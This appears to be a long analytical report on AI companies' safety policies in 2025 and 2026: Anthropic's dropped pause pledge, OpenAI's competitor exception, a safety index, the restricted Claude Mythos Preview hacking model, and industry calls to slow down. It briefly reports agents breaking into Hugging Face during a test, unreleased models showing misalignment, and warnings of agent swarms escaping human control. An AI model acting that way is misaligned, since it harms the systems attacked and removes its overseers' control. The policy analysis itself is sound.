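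The rule changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company switched on the weapons protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like the policy, Claude would have been easier to trick into helping with such weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

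Karnofsky adds that more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can evidently spend a long time unable to prove either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. A strict policy burdens the company most during that time, because it has to take precautions without being able to convince anyone else that they are necessary.

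### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document". The April 2025 rewrite kept two danger levels that trigger a response, High and Critical. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical ability. The critique also concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how much assurance it needs.

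The rewrite also included an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions:

- OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
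- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes imply. The rival must have released something, so a rumour isn't enough. The last condition, that a company must stay safer than the rival it cites, also stops companies from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's normal safeguards rate 100 and a careless developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, and so could a second company with the same exception. Neither could then cite the other as a reason to go lower, because it would have to stay above 41. The least careful developer therefore sets the floor for everyone, and a company at 41 is much less safe than one that stayed at 100.

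The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous model is on sale, a second one may add little to the danger. If five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of severe harm, and none of them considers two points meaningful, together they still add about ten points.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Critics also complained that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Persuasion, a closely related risk, was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above low in 2024.

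OpenAI later wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that European Union law covers. In it, the company says it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where its own practices go beyond the law. The exception therefore matters most for precautions that no law requires.

### What Anthropic changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Karnofsky says Anthropic always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the widespread impression that it had bound itself unconditionally.

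Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse regardless of what others do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, and it promises to delay a model only in certain situations.

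| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
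| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make "a significant effort" to match it |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation people worry about most. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "highly capable" means roughly that the company's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

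The second promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each of three competitors independently has an 80% chance of proving that its precautions are strong, the chance that all three do is 51%. With five competitors it is 33%.

Anthropic benefits if investors believe it is well ahead, but under its promise a clear lead would oblige it to slow down. It may therefore prefer to conclude, when it applies the policy, that competitors are close. That conclusion would be easy to defend while first place on public rankings changes within days, although rankings cover released models and the promise concerns what competitors will soon develop.

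Anthropic also set rules for arguing that its models add little to a danger that other companies have already created. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the outside trust must approve.

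In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This gives the public some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but nobody could show that the company had broken the commitment.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

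Karnofsky gives more practical reasons. The next thresholds seemed to require protecting the model weights against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff had worked hard towards the 2025 safeguards because they were difficult but possible, whereas the next ones were so far out of reach that they no longer motivated anyone.

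He also thinks the old rule put pressure on the testing, because Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. This pressure is a serious argument against strict rules in general. A company that does its own testing can escape a rule by changing it or by finding that a model barely passes, and outsiders are much more likely to notice a change to the rule.

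The timing still looks bad, because Anthropic dropped its promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required better evidence and security, not an automatic pause, but the next threshold for AI research was more demanding. In a public statement in November 2026, critics were still faulting Anthropic for dropping the promise. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that design flaws prompted it, not a belief that current models were very dangerous. Both accounts can be true, since the flaw he describes is that the rule would soon have forced a long pause.

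### Google DeepMind, Meta and the July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the policies of nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. They organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety policies and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

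| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made restraint depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its policy because the reviewers thought it was the most detailed.

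The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy. They also found it unclear which body at the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They thought Meta had backslid on its pause commitments too, and had given its board no power over release decisions. One reviewer thought that all the developers allowed themselves to be less strict when competitors didn't follow similar practices. The index's summary doesn't quote Google DeepMind's or Meta's policy, so it is better evidence that their commitments have weakened than that either company has an exception like OpenAI's.

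The Future of Life Institute's grades have other limits. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so companies that disagree with that policy lose credit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These limits don't make the finding on pauses wrong, and in Anthropic's case anyone can confirm it by comparing the two versions of the company's safety policy.

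Axios printed a reply from only one company, the French developer Mistral, which ranked last in the index. Mistral said the index penalises open models, whose users can add safety controls to suit their needs, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it doesn't address the other four companies' pause commitments.

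### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful ones. This assumes that competitors would keep going at full speed, that the careful company would have used its position to reduce the danger, and that its promise to stop wasn't making other companies more careful.

Nobody has tried a long pause, so there is little evidence on how competitors would respond. In Gan's model, the others slow down somewhat when one company does, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. Karnofsky expects the opposite, saying that some companies not far behind, which he doesn't name, would see a pause as an opportunity.

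How much a pause hurts a company's competitive position depends largely on its length. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra, but the model still quickly won a large share of business spending once it went on sale. A company can evidently delay a release by weeks without losing its position. It would almost certainly lose that position if it paused for several years, which Karnofsky feared the old rule would require.

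Whether stopping is worthwhile also depends on who would take over the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company leads and 12% if its successor does. Stopping is then worthwhile if the slower pace gives safety research enough time to cut the successor's risk by more than a sixth. If the successor's risk is 30%, the cut has to be more than two thirds.

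OpenAI and Google are the companies most likely to take the lead from Anthropic, and their grades in the index are only moderately lower. If those grades are roughly right, Anthropic's argument is weaker than it would be if xAI were about to take the lead. But the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may not reflect how much more dangerous it would be for one company to lead than another.

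There is some evidence that Anthropic uses its position to reduce risk. It built strong protections against weapons misuse, and it now publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of those goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, since starting a project is much easier than making it work. Several of the index's reviewers think the company is adding to the danger by "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. A company can do useful safety research and still speed up the race, and nobody has a good measure of which effect is larger.

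The claim that the old rule had no effect on others is only partly right. Five of the nine companies in the index have now published a safety policy, and according to GovAI, such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky agrees that lawmakers have found it easiest to require what companies already do, but he doesn't think any law has come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. Anthropic's example seems to have led other companies to write policies and test for dangerous abilities, but not to pause.

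Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment can't explain every such change in the industry either. OpenAI published its exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so the commitment was still in force and hadn't stopped a major competitor from making its own safeguards conditional.

### When every company cites the others

If each company is careful only when its competitors are, each can use the others' lack of care to justify its own. Suppose three companies adopt Anthropic's promise to match their competitors' precautions when all of those are strong. If all three start with strong precautions, each has to keep them up, but if all three start with weak ones, the promise requires nothing of them. Either situation can last under the same promise, much as racing and pacing can both last at a 7% hazard in the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model.

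Somebody has to go first to get from the bad outcome to the good one. Anthropic says it intends to show its precautions clearly enough for others to check, which would help. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of a pause, and none offered to go first. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The companies hadn't defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would judge.

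The counter-argument is that a promise no company can keep does little good. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise falsely reassured the public, and breaking it at the last moment would have shown other companies that they can abandon safety commitments whenever these become inconvenient. He also argues that regulators should know that companies can't keep the risk low without them.

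But a company can make its promise harder to break. In 2023 METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, suggested an exception for a company whose competitors were creating unacceptable risks. The company could continue only after exhausting other options, such as lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Few executives would want to make that announcement, so they would have a strong reason to finish the safeguards first. Karnofsky now expects such an announcement to alarm nobody while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous. Even so, he concedes that Anthropic would not obviously have been wrong to keep its old rule until it needed an exception.

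The case against promising a pause of unlimited length is fairly strong, but it is weaker against promising a short one. Anthropic could have committed to delay any model with unfinished safeguards by up to 90 days, whatever its competitors were doing, and to explain publicly if it then went ahead. The company would lose sales during such a delay, but it would probably keep its place at the frontier. This commitment would also fit Karnofsky's own view that the best commitments are ambitious but achievable.

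### Whether companies have used these clauses

Anthropic repeated in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not arisen. The critics of OpenAI's exception covered here cite no case in which the company used it. Any use would be easy to spot if OpenAI followed its own conditions, which require it to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

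Anthropic's new policy is harder to monitor, because a company that hasn't promised to pause doesn't need an exception to continue. The clearest sign that competitors had influenced its decision would be a risk report in which Anthropic called the industry's overall risk high and justified going ahead partly by what competitors were doing. Either company's policy could also have an effect long before that, because a manager who expects competitors to be careless, and knows the company could then relax its own requirements, has less reason to pay for expensive safeguards years in advance.

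## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI wasn't selling models yet, so the delay cost it no revenue.

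Dario Amodei helped build GPT-2 at OpenAI. When OpenAI initially withheld the full model in 2019, critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Seven years later, as chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which customers would have paid for, and critics made the same accusation.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. A data leak had already revealed the model in March, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

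To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to do the second. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model could turn flaws into complete attacks, and this was one of the company's main reasons for limiting access.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it for cyber defence. It named 11 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use, participants would pay $25 per million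 input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models.

Anthropic didn't plan to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped eventually to sell models of that class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It also advertised a lead in the same announcement, reporting that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tests.

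### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
| --- | --- |
| April 7 | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| June 9 | The public (Fable 5, with safeguards) and Glasswing members (Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards) |
| June 12 | No customers, after a US government order |
| June 26 to July 1 | Some American organisations (Mythos 5), then the public again (Fable 5) |
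| October 6 | Also security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

In late April the White House urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Some of the later restraint may therefore have been the government's choice rather than Anthropic's.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and both cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Fable reroutes questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept this division in later versions, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

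The public release came nine weeks after the Mythos announcement and just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, which gave it a reason to hurry. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for its research, told Nolan that the company released Fable then because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

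Anthropic also released Fable sooner by using cruder safeguards than it would have liked, which rerouted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. This is a much better way to save a month than skipping tests, because much of the harm falls on customers, who get worse answers, instead of on people whom a criminal might attack.

Three days after the launch, the government barred foreigners from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable stayed off for 19 days. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stops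 more harmless requests than before.

### Restraint or publicity

On the favourable reading, Anthropic gave up sales so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. In an interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that releasing Mythos would have helped the company commercially. The benefit of the repairs is also an externality, since many of the people who benefited will never pay Anthropic. For example, a repaired operating system protects every hospital that runs it.

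Critics call such warnings doom marketing. Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, though OpenAI was limiting its own hacking model to vetted users that same month. Others make the same charge against AI companies in general. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can double as advertising for the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that such warnings imply the work deserves unprecedented investment and distract from damage AI is already doing.

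Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview could be both sincere and good publicity. How much the company gave up by withholding the model gives some indication of how much it valued caution.

Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $8 billion over the nine weeks before Fable's release. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised revenue by 10%, which is a guess, the company gave up about $800 million. Guesses of 5% and 20% put the loss at about $400 million and $1.6 billion.

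The true loss may be toward the low end, because Anthropic was short of chips. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had more capacity. Chips that ran Mythos couldn't have run other Claude models at the same time, so some of the new sales would have replaced existing ones. This suggests that Anthropic held Mythos back partly because it couldn't have served everyone in April.

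The selected customers brought in far less revenue than a public launch would have. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each. It spent about 15 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so this use may have cost it only about $15 million. If the participants had then bought the same amount every quarter, they would have added less than 1% to Anthropic's revenue.

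All these sums are small next to Anthropic's valuation, which was approaching $1 trillion by June. If the announcement raised the valuation by 0.1%, the owners gained about $1 billion, more than the middle estimate of lost sales. Nobody can tell whether it did, because the shares weren't trading yet. Anthropic probably did give up sales, but too few to rule out publicity as a motive.

Critics also suspect that companies talk about danger to get rules that suit them. After the June shutdown, Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of safeguard failures. Rules built on such a scale could favour large companies, which can afford the round-the-clock monitoring that Anthropic promised. But if Anthropic was seeking favourable regulation, it did so badly.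 The first government order stopped it from selling its best public model for 19 days, while competitors' models stayed on sale. Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* suggested that talking so much about the dangers may have backfired.

### Why refusing to sell proves little

Refusing to sell a model doesn't work as a costly signal of ability, because a company with a mediocre model gives up less revenue by refusing than a company with an excellent one.

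Suppose one company has a strong model that would earn $800 million in nine weeks, and another has a weak model that would earn $50 million. If withholding a model as too dangerous to sell brings publicity worth $300 million, the company with the weak model gains $250 million and the company with the strong model loses $500 million. An investor who saw only the refusal to sell would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

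Anthropic's claim was more believable because it let about 50 organisations, including some competitors, try the model on their own software. Those tests would have exposed a bluff. The refusal to sell the model is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of the model's ability, but it is weaker evidence of motives because refusing could also have raised the company's valuation.

### What outside testers confirmed

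Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on hacking exercises and on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025.

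The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

By April 30 the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, which made Anthropic's lead look very small. In *How good is Mythos?*, the blogger pointestimate compared published scores and found the two models essentially tied on hacking tests, with Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead of the general trend.

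This is partly because people were testing different versions. The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5's figure had risen to three. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

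Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws. It puts the version of Mythos that Glasswing members received about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Several tests in earlier comparisons could not separate the two models because both scored close to the maximum.

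Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

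Outsiders thus confirmed the ability that Anthropic gave as a main reason for restricting access. The long lists of discovered flaws were better publicity but weaker evidence of a leap in ability.

### How fast rivals caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, which meant between October 2026 and October 2027. Axios wrote in early May that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

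Epoch's figures make the forecast look better than it did in May. If frontier models followed the trend, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview in early November, just inside Anthropic's range. A company that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would reach it around August. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. Together, these two facts suggest that Anthropic somewhat overestimated its lead, though neither is a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

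Anthropic had commercial reasons to believe in a long lead. In the June interview Amodei said, "We're very far ahead right now on model quality." The error may also have slowed repairs, since a software company that expected 18 months of safety had less reason to hurry.

OpenAI restricted access to its hacking models but also moved quickly to offer them. It had started a programme for verified security professionals in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, as Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. A week after the announcement, it expanded the programme to thousands of people and gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026).

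The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* treats this as a direct response to Glasswing. A week is very little time to adapt and test a model, so OpenAI had probably started earlier, perhaps after the March leak or for reasons of its own. OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models in the coming months. At most, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's announcement affected the launch date and how many people OpenAI gave access to the model.

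In May, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said this version was roughly as capable as Mythos. The public could already use GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards, while Anthropic offered the public nothing of the same class until June. No published document shows that this competition hastened Fable's release. But Anthropic was losing sales by withholding a model when customers could buy something close to it elsewhere, and each additional week of withholding it helped defenders less.

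Anthropic and OpenAI each sell the public a model with its hacking abilities blocked and give vetted users a less restricted version. Amodei argues that responsible companies can shame others into adopting their standards, which he calls a "race to the top". The similarity between the two companies' arrangements is at best a weak example of this, because OpenAI's programme began too early for Mythos to have inspired it.

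There is less evidence about Google. As a Glasswing partner, it used Mythos Preview to check its own software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, had completed none of the tasks on one demanding hacking benchmark, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview, so Google may have had little to restrict in April. In October it opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, but this doesn't show that Google feared misuse, because companies often limit access to unfinished products.

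Chinese developers faced a different choice because many of them release their models for download. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't reroute their questions or cut off a criminal's access. The maker can leave hacking material out of the training, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model on it later. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 impressed people in Silicon Valley in June by matching models like Opus 4.8 on long independent tasks. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 safe enough to answer the questions it wouldn't let Fable answer. Opus 4.8 scored 17% on the benchmark where Mythos Preview scored 29%.

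Amodei said in May 2026 that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's, and that companies had roughly that long to repair their software. By that estimate, the period for repairs could end as early as November. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months.

Withholding Mythos could help only if thousands of other organisations used the delay to install repairs. Amodei said in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* that the model had found tens of thousands of flaws that Anthropic hadn't announced, because the software's owners had repaired only a small fraction of them.

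## Calls to slow down while companies prepared to sell shares, August to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Within two months, the heads of several leading AI companies said development might have to slow down. Investors stood to gain or lose money depending on whether they meant it. On June 1, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares (Anthropic, 2026), and investors expected OpenAI to follow.

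| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it is pausing some work and delaying GPT-6 Astra |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for slower capability gains, and Sam Altman rules out a share sale in 2026 |
| September 19 | Reuters reports that Anthropic is considering a new model to counter Astra |
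| September 29 | Company leaders sign an accord at the White House |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

### A letter asking for a way to slow down

In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, including Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 and mentions Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names.

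None of the signers promised to slow anything down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". In his view, the companies wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

Some signers had doubts even about that. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes these comments.

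OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. It said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might speed up its own development so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. That view does not require OpenAI to change any of its plans for this year.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a statement of good intentions changes nothing. But Fudenberg and Koh's model also has a middle range of danger where each company would hold back if it expected the other to. A letter can help in that range, even though signers give up nothing by signing it, because each company learns that people at the other would like to slow down too.

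### OpenAI delays Astra

On August 14, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards it described. Four days later, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work on models and slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

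Astra went on sale 16 days after that announcement. The delay may have been longer, because OpenAI could have started holding the model back before it said so, and the original launch date isn't public. OpenAI didn't name the other paused projects or give an end date in the announcement that Axios covered. It had paused training once before, after the July break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

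OpenAI's safety policy was little help in judging the release, because it didn't settle how to respond to a Critical ability and OpenAI was already rewriting the policy. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level, decided that the security it added during the delay was enough for a Critical model, or changed what it counts as Critical.

The government may have known more. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the largest AI companies on August 4 and agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Axios describes a voluntary federal review that both OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with, but the government hadn't published the details.

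Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing doesn't require a fixed delay, only enough time for a company to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and said more researchers would have left without it. Achiam had recently left, as had the company's head of ethics and two people who had led safety teams. One of them was Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's shorter testing times in 2025.

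If Freedman is right about the researchers, competition for staff made OpenAI more careful. Most of the economic models don't account for this effect because the companies in them have no employees who could leave.

The pause also counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument that a company can't slow down alone, since OpenAI slowed down just after its main rival announced that it wouldn't.

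### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's next model

The day after Astra's release, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called for a joint slowdown. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked AI companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing their work. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken growth in capability.

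Amodei made a similar appeal on September 12, in an essay about swarms of AI agents that could take over the internet and escape human control. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make models more capable. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On the same day, Altman confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so.

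A week later, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in which three sources said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its own share sale. One person said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Executives were also discussing how to balance spending on new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about how soon companies would make a profit.

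The Reuters report comes closer than any other public evidence from that autumn to showing that a rival's product affected a company's release plans. However, it describes what Anthropic was discussing, not what it decided. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about seven weeks after the report and ten days before its shares began trading. The sources may have meant Fable 5.2, but the report doesn't name a model.

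Amodei hadn't broken a promise. He had asked the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic had been saying since February that it wouldn't commit to pausing while close competitors with weak safeguards carried on. He also wrote about how fast companies improve their models, while the Reuters sources were talking about a release, so Anthropic might have sold a model it had already trained and worked more slowly on the next. But nothing Anthropic released that autumn suggests it was slowing down.

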